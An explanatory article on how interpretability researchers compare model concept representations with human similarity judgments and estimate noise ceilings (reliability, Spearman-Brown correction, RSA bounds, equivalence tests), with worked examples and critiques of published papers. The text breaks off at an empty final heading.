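# What It Means When an Interpretability Method Reaches the Human Noise Ceiling

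## How model concepts are compared with human ones, and why a ceiling is needed

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside neural networks. Many of its methods take a trained model and find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept such as "dog". To find out whether these patterns resemble human concepts, researchers compare them with people's judgments of how alike things are. Those judgments are noisy, so researchers usually compare a model's score with the *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best score any model could get on that data. Some recent work reports scores at about the human level. For instance, *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes concept representations in language models that align with human ones as closely as people align with each other.

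### What the methods extract

A neural network passes a word or an image through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units, or neurons, each with a numerical value called its activation. A concept representation is the part of these activations that a method assigns to a concept, and this part differs between methods.

An *embedding* is the list of all the activations that a word or image produces at one layer. A *concept direction* is a line through the space of activations, along which inputs that involve the concept separate from inputs that do not. Researchers also use such directions to change what a model does. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes "steering vectors", which push the activations towards a desirable concept while the model is running. Raw activations tend to mix several meanings, so researchers use *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that decompose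 a language model's hidden states into sparse features that people can read (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). A method may also pick out a *set of neurons*, each of which has activity that separates text about the concept from other text on its own.

Researchers can measure how far apart two concepts are in a model by comparing their embeddings, directions or sets of neurons. For embeddings and directions, they usually calculate the distance from the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. For sets of neurons, they can calculate it from how much the sets overlap, as *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) does.

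Psychologists cannot observe human concepts directly, so they have to infer mental representations from behaviour. Judgments of similarity are one of their main sources of evidence. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) starts from this difficulty.

### Comparing two tables of distances

Take four concepts: dog, cat, car and bus. Suppose that a person rates the difference between each two of them on a scale from 0 (no difference at all) to 10, with this result:

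| Person | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| cat | 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| car | 7 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| bus | 8 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose too that the distances between a model's representations of the same four concepts (1 minus the cosine) come out like this:

| Model | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| cat | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
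| car | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 |
| bus | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 |

Each table is a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, or RDM. Its diagonal is zero because nothing differs from itself, and its lower half repeats the upper half, so each matrix holds six informative numbers, one per pair. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) correlates the six numbers in one matrix with the six in the other.

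An ordinary (Pearson) correlation gives 0.97 here. It assumes, though, that the two sets of distances stand in a straight-line relation, and there is seldom any reason to expect that of a rating scale and a cosine. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, therefore recommend comparing only the rank order of the distances. The person puts dog–cat closest, followed by car–bus, dog–car, dog–bus, cat–car and cat–bus. The model has the same order except for two swaps: it puts car–bus ahead of dog–cat, and cat–car ahead of dog–bus. Four pairs are each one place out, so the squared differences in rank, *d*², add up to 4. Spearman's rank correlation for *n* pairs is

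1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89.

Such a figure means little with only six pairs. Real studies use more items, and 96 pictures, for example, make 4,560 pairs.

This procedure does not require anyone to decide which unit of the model corresponds to which part of a mind or brain, and it was invented for that reason. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which introduced the framework to neuroscience, describes the difficulty of matching a model's units to the channels of a brain recording, or one kind of recording to another. It compares the matrices instead of the activity patterns, because the matrices' rows and columns are the same items whatever system produced them. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) recounts an early application, in which experimenters showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys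 with electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and to people in a brain scanner. The electrodes had no counterparts in the scan, but the two matrices could still be compared, and they showed similar structure.

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) records only the distances between items, so it doesn't show which units carry the information or how the system uses it.

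### Where the human numbers come from

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) names three designs for collecting human similarity data: ratings of pairs, odd-one-out choices and spatial arrangement.

The most direct method is to rate pairs. A person sees two items and gives a number for their similarity. This takes a lot of work, because *n* items make (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten items and 4,950 for a hundred. *Inverse MDS* (Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2012) adds that a rater's sense of the scale may drift over a long session, because the earlier answers are no longer in view. Some datasets cover only a selection of pairs. The MEN collection, which Fedzechkina and colleagues used, has ratings from online workers for 3,000 pairs of words. These ratings don't fill a whole matrix, but a researcher can correlate them with the model's distances in the same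 way.

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one that fits least. The choice implies that the other two are more similar to each other than either is to the third, as *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) explains. The same test can be applied to a network by finding its most similar pair and counting the remaining item as its choice. The network's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human one. This score is an accuracy rather than a correlation, and random guessing would score about one third.

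Spatial arrangement is faster. People drag pictures around a screen and put similar things close together, so each move sets several distances at once. But a screen has only two dimensions, and human similarity may well need more. Kriegeskorte and Mur's method has people arrange the full set first and then subsets of it. A program then finds the single matrix that best fits the arrangements.

Their validation experiment gives some idea of how consistent such data are. Four volunteers judged 12 shapes using the arrangement task and two pair-based methods, then repeated all three tasks two to four days later. For each method, the group's matrices from the two sessions correlated at about 0.93. The matrix from the arrangement task correlated with those from the pair-based methods at between 0.85 and 0.89. Kriegeskorte and Mur rightly treat these good results as support for the method, but the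 volunteers did not quite reproduce their own answers within a week, and their answers differed a little more when the task changed.

Some of the variation in similarity judgments is systematic. A cat and a dog may seem more alike when the set also includes a bird, and people may judge Korea to be more similar to China than China is to Korea. A symmetric matrix stores only one number per pair, so it can't represent either effect. Both appear as disagreement in the data, and a model with one fixed distance per pair cannot separate them from noise.

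### Why a perfect model scores below 1

In the four-concept example, if a second person orders the six pairs exactly as the model does, the first person's ordering correlates at 0.89 with both the second person's and the model's. The model then agrees with the first person as closely as another person does. Many claims of human-level similarity take this form.

No model could score 1 with both people, because it gives only one ordering and they gave two. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports the same situation in a real experiment. Each model made one set of predictions for everyone who saw a given set of faces, but the participants' responses varied, so even an ideal model could not have matched them perfectly. A model could still score higher than 0.89, the correlation between the two people. An ordering that treats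 dog–cat and car–bus as tied, and dog–bus and cat–car as tied, correlates at 0.97 with each of them. Two people agree less with each other because both have their own quirks, so a model that captured only what people share would agree better with each person.

Careless ratings can lower a model's score just as differences of opinion can. A score of 0.89 could mean that the model's ordering is correct and the first person misplaced a few pairs, or that the person's ratings were exact and the model got the two swaps wrong. In the first case, the model has nothing left to improve. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how closely the ratings would match if the same person, or someone else, rated the pairs again.

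Nili and colleagues define the noise ceiling as the correlation one would expect from the unknown true model, given the noise in the data. If the best available model falls short of the ceiling, they advise researchers to look for a better model. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, they advise improving the experiment, since cleaner data might reveal faults that the noise now hides. Reaching a low ceiling is weak evidence that a model is right, because many different models may fit noisy data equally well.

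A noise ceiling also makes scores from different datasets comparable. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026), which is about models that predict brain recordings rather than about RSA, says that the ceiling changes the question from how high a score is to how much of the explainable variance a model has explained. Suppose one model correlates at 0.60 with data whose ceiling is 0.65, and another at 0.70 with data whose ceiling is 0.95. The share of variance that a model accounts for is the square of its correlation, so the first model has explained 0.36 out of a possible 0.42, or about 85 per cent, and the second 0.49 out of 0.90, or about 54 per cent. The second model has the higher score but leaves much more of the explainable variance in its data unexplained.

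### Similar concepts and shared values

Researchers use "alignment" to mean two different things, and a claim about the noise ceiling concerns only the first. *Representational alignment* is how closely the internal representations of two systems agree, which RSA measures by comparing their matrices. *Value alignment* is whether people would endorse what a system pursues and how it acts.

The way a system represents its inputs is only loosely connected to its outputs. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that two sorting algorithms can return the same list by very different steps, so matching outputs do not require matching representations. Two systems can also represent their inputs alike at an early stage of processing and then diverge, so representational alignment does not guarantee aligned outputs. Still, what a system represents constrains what it can easily learn to do, and Muttenthaler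 and colleagues regard closer representations as one possible tool for aligning outputs.

A model can have human-like concepts without having human-like values. It could place "lie" next to "deceit" and far from "honesty", as people do, and still deceive people, just as a person who understands these words can still lie. Even so, some of the interest in human-like concepts comes from the hope that they bear on safety. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that safe and trustworthy deployment of language models requires alignment between model and human concepts. *Towards Integrated Alignment* is more cautious, and warns that methods of this kind may measure alignment to concepts with little or no bearing on how a model performs a given task.

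A claim that an interpretability method has reached the human noise ceiling raises three questions. The first is whether the ceiling was estimated correctly. Maier and colleagues found that existing estimators for brain recordings come out too low in various settings, and a ceiling that is too low is easier to reach. The second is whether the model's score still reaches the ceiling when both are based on the same human data. The third is what reaching it would show about the model's concepts, the computations that use them, or the values it acts on.

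## Reliability and the highest correlation a perfect model can reach

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how to estimate the correlation between two traits when the tests for them are unreliable. His work began *classical test theory*, and the formula for the noise ceiling follows from it in a few lines. Researchers still often get the ceiling wrong, and the most common mistake makes their models look better than they are.

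### Signal, noise and reliability

Classical test theory treats every measurement as the sum of two parts. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, give the example of a man who walks to work in 16 minutes one day, 15.5 the next and 16.5 the day after. His *true score* is the average he would get over endless repetitions, and the rest is error. For similarity judgments, the true score of the pair dog–cat is the average rating that an endless supply of raters would give it. In symbols,

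*x* = *s* + *e*,

where *x* is the measurement, *s* the true score or signal, and *e* the error or noise. Since *s* is the long-run average, the errors average out to zero for every item, so they have no correlation with the signal. The variances therefore add up. If *S* is the variance of the signal across items and *N* the variance of the noise, the measurements have a variance of *S* + *N*. *Reliability* is the signal's share of it:

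*R* = *S* / (*S* + *N*).

With a signal variance of 3 and a noise variance of 1, for example, reliability is 0.75.

"True" here means whatever recurs in every repetition, including bias. If the wording of a rating scale leads everyone to overrate how alike animals are, that bias is part of the signal, and a model has to reproduce it to reach the ceiling. Revelle and Condon also point out that one researcher's signal may be another's noise. A rater's personal view of dogs and cats is noise in a study of what people think on average, but signal in a study of that rater.

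Reliability also depends on which items the researcher picks. Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* describes two hypothetical experimenters who measure reaction times. Dr. Careful makes sure that all participants are equally rested and fed, and Dr. Sloppy does not. Dr. Sloppy gets the higher reliability because tiredness and hunger add real differences between participants, which increases *S* without changing *N*. Similarity data should behave the same way. In a list of pairs that ranges from dog–cat to dog–tax, the signal varies a lot, so reliability is high. If every pair consists of two mammals, reliability will be lower even if the raters are equally careful.

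### Why the ceiling is a square root

The true model, whose score sets the noise ceiling, predicts *s* for every item. Its covariance with the data is *S*, because the noise has nothing to do with it, so its correlation with the data is

*S* / (√*S* × √(*S* + *N*)) = √(*S* / (*S* + *N*)) = √*R*.

No other model can do better. Let *m* be the predictions of any model at all. They depend only on the items, so they can covary with the data only through the signal, and it follows that

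corr(*m*, *x*) = corr(*m*, *s*) × √*R*.

The first factor on the right can't be more than 1, so the score can't be more than √*R*. The blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* derives the same result at greater length, by finding which of all possible functions of the items has the highest correlation.

The same equation implies that dividing a model's score, *r*, by √*R* estimates how well the model would correlate with noise-free data. The square of that estimate, *r*²/*R*, is the share of the explainable variance that the model explains.

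*Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) gives a ceiling that assumes unlimited training data. If a model has to be fitted to limited data first, even the right model would score somewhat below this ceiling, because its fitted weights would be slightly off.

So far only the human data have been noisy. If both sides are noisy, with reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, the noise on each side inflates the variance and leaves the covariance unchanged. The observed correlation is then

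*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

Spearman's *correction for attenuation* divides the observed correlation by that square root. Revelle and Condon recount that it raised the correlation between brothers' "mental characters" in his data from 0.52 to 0.81. The correction is valid only if the errors in the two measurements are independent of each other and of the true scores. If the same passing mood pushed both measurements up or down, some of the observed correlation would be noise, and the correction would magnify it.

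A model that always gives the same output has a reliability of 1, so its reliability drops out of the formula. But copies of one network that start training from different random values may make different predictions. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which has networks predict how authentic people find an image, takes the average correlation between ten variants of a network as the model's reliability. It lowers the ceiling to the square root of human reliability times model reliability. With 0.75 for the people and 0.90 for the model, the ceiling would be 0.82 instead of 0.87. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (2026) makes a similar allowance when it compares dissimilarity matrices, using one reliability for each participant and one for the trained copies of the network.

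The attenuation formula can also show that noise does not explain a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant context changes language models' answers to each question in a benchmark, and found that these effects were almost uncorrelated between models. The measurements were noisy, but on one benchmark even the noisiest model's measurements had a reliability of 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more, so the models did differ in which questions were affected.

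### Estimating reliability from two halves

We can't separate *S* from *N* using a single set of ratings. Spearman saw that two sets are enough, provided that they have the same signal and independent noise of the same size. Their covariance is then *S* and each has a variance of *S* + *N*, so their correlation is *S* / (*S* + *N*), which is the reliability. The formula has no square root this time because both sets of ratings are noisy.

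Researchers usually have only one group of raters, so they split it at random into two halves, average the ratings in each half and correlate the averages. This *split-half correlation*, *r*, is the reliability of an average over half the raters. The average over all of them is less noisy, and the Spearman-Brown formula works out by how much. Averaging over *k* times as many raters leaves the signal variance at *S* and divides the noise variance by *k*. The new reliability is therefore

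*S* / (*S* + *N*/*k*) = *kS* / (*kS* + *N*) = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*),

where the last step divides top and bottom by *S* + *N*. Going from half the raters to all of them means that *k* = 2, so the full reliability is 2*r*/(1 + *r*) and the ceiling is its square root.

The derivation assumes that all raters have the same expected answer for each item, and that their errors are independent and equally large. Revelle and Condon quote the psychometrician Kelley, who wrote in 1942 that a reliability coefficient embodies "a belief or point of view of the investigator". Real raters don't quite meet these assumptions, since some are more careless than others and some see the items differently. If raters share errors, perhaps because they all saw the pairs in the same order, both halves contain the same errors and the formula counts them as signal. Maier and colleagues note that in brain recordings,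 shared noise of this kind inflates every estimator they studied.

The derivation is for Pearson correlations, but representational similarity analysis often uses rank correlations. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions* (2026) applies both formulas to rankings and warns that they are then only approximate.

The estimate is also uncertain. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* explains that it is biased in small samples and can perform poorly when the halves hardly correlate. Its author's laboratory typically used it with hundreds of images and about 50 repetitions of each. A single random split may be unrepresentative, so Maier and colleagues advise averaging over many splits, after applying the Spearman-Brown correction and before taking the square root.

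The highest correlation a model can reach depends heavily on the number of raters. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in pictures, and they agreed very little. The ceiling was 0.366 with a single rating per image, 0.780 with the average of ten and 0.870 with the average of twenty. It more than doubled although the people and their opinions stayed the same. A reported human ceiling is therefore incomplete without the number of raters.

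### The missing square root

Split-half reliability is the highest *share of variance* a model can explain, and its square root is the highest correlation a model can reach. In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain* (2025), van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart describe the common mistake of taking the reliability itself for the highest correlation, because it looks like one. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, so researchers who leave out the root get a ceiling that is too low. In a systematic analysis of the literature, they found that this overly permissive reading was the most common one. Maier and colleagues also list the missing root among the common pitfalls, and add that the root should not be taken when the model's score is itself a share of variance (*R*²).

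Suppose that two halves of the raters correlate at 0.60. The reliability of the full average is 2 × 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.75, and the ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87. A model that correlates at 0.70 with the full average then looks very different depending on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | Value | Model's score as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the halves | 0.60 | 117% |
| Reliability of the full average | 0.75 | 93% |
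| Square root of that reliability | 0.87 | 81% |

Only the last row uses the right ceiling. The model explains 0.49 of the variance out of a possible 0.75, or 65 per cent. Someone who read "93 per cent of the noise ceiling" would be unlikely to guess that about a third of the explainable variance was still unexplained.

The mistake matters most when reliability is low. A model whose correlation equals the reliability *R* explains a fraction *R*²/*R* = *R* of the explainable variance, even though it appears to have reached the ceiling. That fraction is 96% when the reliability is 0.96 but only 50% when it is 0.50.

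*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which compares the emotions that models predict for pictures with people's ratings, is a recent example. It correlates the average ratings from two halves of the raters and treats the result as the highest correlation any model can reach, without applying the Spearman-Brown correction or taking the square root. For one set of pictures it has no individual ratings, so it estimates the full reliability from the spread of the ratings and then lowers this estimate to match the half-sample figures. On the other set, the halves correlate at 0.93 on average, which implies a true ceiling of 0.98. The best model reaches 98 per cent or more of the stated ceiling for several emotions. When the stated ceiling is 0.93, 98 per cent of it is about 93 per cent of the true ceiling, so the error is modest.

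The difference between the split-half correlation and the correct ceiling is larger for arousal, where the halves correlate at only 0.69 and the ceiling should be 0.90. The paper concludes that the model's poor score on arousal reflects a real weakness, not just noise in the ratings. The correct ceiling strengthens that conclusion because it widens the gap between the model's score and the highest score it could reach.

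The same mistake occurs with other estimates of reliability. An *intraclass correlation* compares the variance between items with the variance among ratings of the same item, and one version gives the reliability of an average of several ratings. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) correctly describes this version as a proportion of variance but treats it as the correlation that an ideal model would reach. *SCRIBE* (2026), which also compares models with averaged human ratings, uses the square root of the same kind of coefficient instead.

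Squaring at the wrong step causes a similar error. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* (2020) divides a model's correlation by the Spearman-Brown-corrected reliability, squares the result and reports it as variance explained. But the reliability is already a share of variance, so only the model's correlation should be squared. In the example above, this method would give (0.70/0.75)², or 87 per cent, instead of the correct 0.70²/0.75, or 65 per cent.

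### One rater or the average of many

Even with a correct formula, comparing a model's score with the ceiling can be misleading if the two use different *targets*, meaning the human data to be predicted. The target can be one person's responses or the average of many people's. Averages are less noisy, so correlations with them tend to be higher.

Suppose there are 20 raters, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3 for each rater. One rater's reliability is 1/4, so any two raters correlate at 0.25. A perfect model correlates at √0.25 = 0.50 with a single rater. Averaging all 20 raters reduces the noise variance to 3/20 = 0.15. The average has a reliability of 1/1.15, or about 0.87, and a perfect model correlates with it at about 0.93.

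Suppose a model correlates at 0.50 with the average. It then explains 0.25 of the variance in that average out of a possible 0.87, which is 29 per cent of the explainable variance. It would be careless to call this superhuman agreement or to say the model is at the noise ceiling, even though its score is twice the 0.25 correlation between individual raters and equals the ceiling for a single rater.

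To compare like with like, we can work out how the same model would do against one rater, and how a twenty-first rater would do against the average:

| Target | Another rater | This model | A perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Average of 20 raters | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

In either row the model is slightly better than one more person and far below a perfect model. A single rater's scores in this example contain three times as much noise as signal, so matching one rater is easy. A model that does exactly as well as another rater explains only a quarter of the explainable variance. Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other is therefore a much lower standard than reaching the noise ceiling, and it gets lower as the raters get noisier.

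Real ratings can be almost this noisy. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses scores that 80 trained raters gave to 140 samples of language learners' speech. Two raters agreed with each other at about 0.39 on average, and one rater agreed with the consensus of all 80 at about 0.6. The theoretical maximum for a model against that consensus was 0.99. According to the paper, an automatic scorer at around 0.8 would match or beat one trained person and still have room to improve. By the arithmetic above, a scorer at 0.80 explains about 65 per cent of the explainable variance, and one at 0.60, level with a typical rater, explains about 37 per cent.

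In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) ran simulations in which models agreed with an annotator better than two annotators agreed with each other, especially when the annotators were noisy. Agreement between annotators was therefore not the limit on a model's performance in these simulations, though many people in natural language processing treat it as one.

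*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions* split survey respondents into random halves and, within each half, ranked the questions by how strongly the answers depended on ideology. The rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.35, while a language model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with the ranking from a half. The model's correlation was higher because its predictions had no sampling noise. It was still below the ceiling for a perfect model, which for a half-sample is about √0.35, or 0.59.

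Even a small difference in targets can make a result harder to interpret. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge labelled 168 images. The judge correlated at 0.698 with the mean of the four people, while each person correlated at between 0.587 and 0.657 with the mean of the other three. The paper calls the human figures a ceiling. The judge's figure is higher, but it was measured against an average of four people instead of three.

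The formulas in this section make the two comparable. If the annotators' errors are independent and equally large, a typical human figure of 0.62 implies a reliability of about 0.51 for one person and 0.80 for the mean of four. A fifth person would then correlate with that mean at about 0.64, and a perfect judge at about 0.90. So the paper is probably right that a fifth person would do no better than the judge, although the images were chosen to cover the judge's range of scores, which may have helped it. But the judge explains only about 60 per cent of the explainable variance.

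The score and the ceiling can also be mismatched if they are based on different amounts of data. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) correlates a structural statistic of each attention head, a component of a language model, with the effect of intervening on that head. It computes this correlation from the full text but the ceiling from reliabilities for half of it, without the Spearman-Brown step. If both reliabilities were 0.60, this ceiling would be 0.60, while the ceiling for the full text would be 0.75. The paper acknowledges the problem and describes its adjusted figure as a diagnostic, not a calibrated estimate.

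The safest remedy is to score people and models against the same data. *SCRIBE* holds back four raters, averages their ratings, and correlates that average with both its models' predictions and the remaining raters' ratings. A single remaining rater's correlation with the average is between 0.37 and 0.54, depending on the condition, and averaging more of the remaining raters sets a higher standard for the models. Since the target is the same throughout, a model that beats a single rater can't have done so because its target was easier.

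## The lower and upper bounds used in representational similarity analysis

Researchers who use representational similarity analysis (RSA) usually report the noise ceiling as a range between a lower and an upper bound, following the toolbox that Nili and colleagues released in 2014. The range appears as a grey band on a bar chart of model scores, and people say that a model has reached the noise ceiling when its bar touches the band. The bounds and the model's score are all computed against each person's own matrix, which avoids the mismatches described in the last section. But both bounds depend on how many people took part, and a model's bar can touch the band for reasons that have little to do with how good the model is.

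### Computing the bounds

The procedure has five steps.

1. Make one dissimilarity matrix for each person and one for the model.
2. Replace the distances in each matrix with their ranks. (For a Pearson correlation, rescale them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 instead.)
3. Correlate the model's matrix with each person's matrix. The average of these correlations is the model's score.
4. Average the matrices of all the people, and correlate each person's matrix with that average. The mean of these correlations is the upper bound.
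5. For each person in turn, average everyone else's matrices and correlate the result with the matrix of the person left out. The mean of these correlations is the lower bound.

In the four-concept example, the two people's orderings of the six pairs correlate at 0.89. When one person is left out, the average of the others is the other person's ordering, so the lower bound is also 0.89. Their average ranking, the ordering with two ties, correlates at 0.97 with each of them, so the upper bound is 0.97.

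This only works if everyone judges the same items. The face study *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* met this condition without full matrices. It split 864 people into groups of 12, and everyone in a group ordered the same sets of six face pairs. If each online worker rates a different handful of pairs, there are no individual matrices to leave out.

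### Why the average matrix scores highest

The upper bound rests on a short proof. If each person's ranks and the model's are rescaled to average zero and have squares that add up to 1, the correlation between any two lists is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A model's average correlation with all the people is therefore the sum of its products with their average list. That sum is largest when the model's list is proportional to the average list, so no other matrix can have a higher average correlation with these people.

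Kriegeskorte, in *Advanced topics in RSA*, makes the same argument geometrically. If each rescaled matrix is a point in space, the squared distance between two points is 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is their correlation. Maximizing the average correlation therefore means minimizing the total squared distance, and the mean of the points minimizes that total.

The proof also gives a formula. If *r̄* is the average correlation between two people and *n* is the number of people, then

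upper bound = √(*r̄* + (1 − *r̄*)/*n*).

For the two people above, this is √(0.886 + 0.114/2), or 0.97. The formula holds for any set of untied rankings, whatever kind of noise they contain.

Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation that counts how many pairs of distances two matrices put in the same order, has no such shortcut, so Nili and colleagues search for the best matrix step by step. They still recommend τ_A when some models predict ties, because Spearman's correlation can give a model a higher score for predicting a tie where the order is hard to get right. They simulated data for 12 people and 92 images, using a true matrix with separate clusters for animate and inanimate objects and finer structure inside the clusters. Only the true model reached the ceiling under τ_A, but under Spearman's correlation, two cruder models that contained little more than categories scored significantly higher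 than the true model and fell between the lower and upper bounds.

This matters for claims about concepts, because a model that only sorted words into categories such as animals and vehicles might reach a Spearman ceiling without capturing any finer distinctions. In *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) now prefer a version of Spearman's correlation that averages over random ways of breaking the ties. This version avoids the problem and is much faster to compute than τ_A.

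### Why one bound is too high and the other too low

The ceiling we want is the true model's score against a single rater, which is 0.50 in the example with 20 raters (signal variance 1, noise variance 3).

The upper bound comes out higher because each rater's own noise is part of the average. One twentieth of it is there, so the covariance between a rater and the average is 1 + 3/20 = 1.15, where the signal alone would give 1. The average also has a variance of 1.15, and the correlation is

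1.15 / (√4 × √1.15) ≈ 0.54.

Leaving the rater out removes this advantage, and the covariance drops back to 1. But the average of the other 19 raters still contains some noise of its own, which the true model would not. Its variance is 1 + 3/19, or about 1.16, and the correlation is

1 / (√4 × √1.16) ≈ 0.46.

Schütt and colleagues describe the two errors in terms of overfitting. A model with one adjustable number for every pair of items can produce any matrix, including the true one. The upper bound is this model's score on the people whose data it was fitted to, and the lower bound is its score on a new person. Because the model overfits, it scores higher than the true matrix would in the first case and, with limited data, slightly lower in the second.

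The two bounds are not equally firm. No single matrix can beat the upper bound on the people in the study. The lower bound is below the true model's score only on average, and in a particular sample the true model could fall under it by bad luck. A model can also score above the lower bound without being superhuman, since it only has to predict a person better than 19 noisy people do. (The upper bound can fail if researchers fit a separate version of a model to each person, but Maier and colleagues note that RSA's single shared prediction avoids this bias.)

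More people bring the bounds together. The table keeps the same kind of rater throughout, so the true ceiling is always 0.50.

| People | Lower bound | Upper bound | Explainable variance explained at the lower bound | Upper bound if the data are pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 57% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 75% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 86% | 0.22 |
| 80 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 96% | 0.11 |

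A model that just reaches the lower bound predicts one person's data as well as the average of the other people's data does. It therefore explains a share of the explainable variance equal to the reliability of that average. This leaves almost nothing to explain with 80 people but more than 40 per cent with five, even though a chart would still show the model touching the band.

All of these figures measure agreement with one person at a time, so the band doesn't apply to a model's correlation with the group's average matrix.

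### A ceiling where there is no signal

If raters answer at random, the average correlation between two of them is zero, and the formula for the upper bound reduces to 1/√*n*. The bound stays above zero only because each rater's own answers are included in the average. It would be 0.45 for five such raters and about 0.29 for 12, the group size in the face study. The lower bound would stay near zero. An upper bound reported alone is therefore not evidence that people agree.

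Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, had this problem when they compared 17 sets of features, most of them from image models, with brain recordings (EEG) of 61 people who looked at 55 street scenes in Berlin. With 61 people, pure noise would give an upper bound of 1/√*n*, or 0.128, and the best model scored 0.098. Tan and Deng therefore measured their models against the lower bound. It was 0.000 around the time a picture appeared, before the recordings contained any reliable trace of it, and 0.193 in the main period of the analysis.

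The best model scored 0.098, which is 51 per cent of that lower bound. Squaring 51 per cent gives 26 per cent, which overstates the share of explainable variance that the model explained, because the lower bound is below the true ceiling. By the formulas above, a lower bound of 0.193 with 61 people implies a true ceiling of about 0.22. The model then explained (0.098/0.22)², or about a fifth, of the explainable variance, which agrees with the figure that Tan and Deng give.

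A lower bound well above zero shows only that people's matrices have something in common, which may not be what the study is about. In the experiment Tan and Deng analysed, participants saw scenes in two blocks, and each scene was in the same block for everyone. Brain responses differed somewhat between the blocks, so scenes from different blocks looked less alike in every participant's data. Before Tan and Deng corrected for this, a matrix that recorded only each scene's block reached 78 per cent of the lower bound. After the correction, it scored about zero. Leaving people out doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the artefact is also in everyone else's data. A rating study could have the same problem if everyone sees the same words together in the same session.

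### Failing to reject a model

Schütt and colleagues say only that a model whose score is not significantly below the ceiling "cannot be statistically rejected". The model may be right, or the data may be too poor to show that it is wrong.

Say that a model scores 0.05 below the lower bound. The standard error of this gap measures how much it would vary if someone repeated the experiment. Here is the same gap in a small, noisy study and in a large, precise one:

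| | Noisy study | Precise study |
|---|---|---|
| Gap below the lower bound | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard error | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gap divided by standard error | 1.25 | 5 |
| Significantly below the ceiling? | No | Yes |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | −0.03 to 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

Under the usual rule, the model reaches the ceiling in the noisy study but not in the precise one, although it did equally well in both. If differences between people are the only source of uncertainty, cutting the standard error from 0.04 to 0.01 takes 16 times as many people. Researchers who recruited that many could no longer report that the model reached the ceiling.

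To show that a model matches the ceiling, or nearly does, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They decide beforehand on the largest gap they would consider negligible, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Suppose they choose 0.10. A noisy study whose confidence interval for the gap includes zero and extends to 0.13 fails the test. A precise study whose interval lies above zero and ends at 0.07 passes, although it also shows that the model falls short of the ceiling. If researchers instead test only for a significant difference from the ceiling, they can claim human-level similarity from the noisy study but not from the precise one.

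Having fewer people also helps a model by lowering the lower bound. In the example from the earlier table, where the true ceiling is 0.50, a model that scores 0.40 explains 64 per cent of the explainable variance. With five people, the lower bound is 0.38, so the model is above it and no test could find it significantly below. With 20 people, the lower bound rises to 0.46, and the model is clearly below it.

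The choice of items can also hide a model's failures. The face study compared six networks with the same architecture but trained on different tasks, such as recognising people, classifying objects or reconstructing images. On randomly chosen frontal views of computer-generated faces, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted people's judgments. The researchers then picked pairs of faces on which the networks made conflicting predictions. On these pairs, four of the networks did significantly better than the other two, and the gap between the best network and the ceiling grew. In earlier work with random faces, very different kinds of model had all come close to the ceiling. They can't all be the right account of how people see faces, so coming close to the ceiling on those items was weak evidence for any of them.

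### Treating the concepts as a sample

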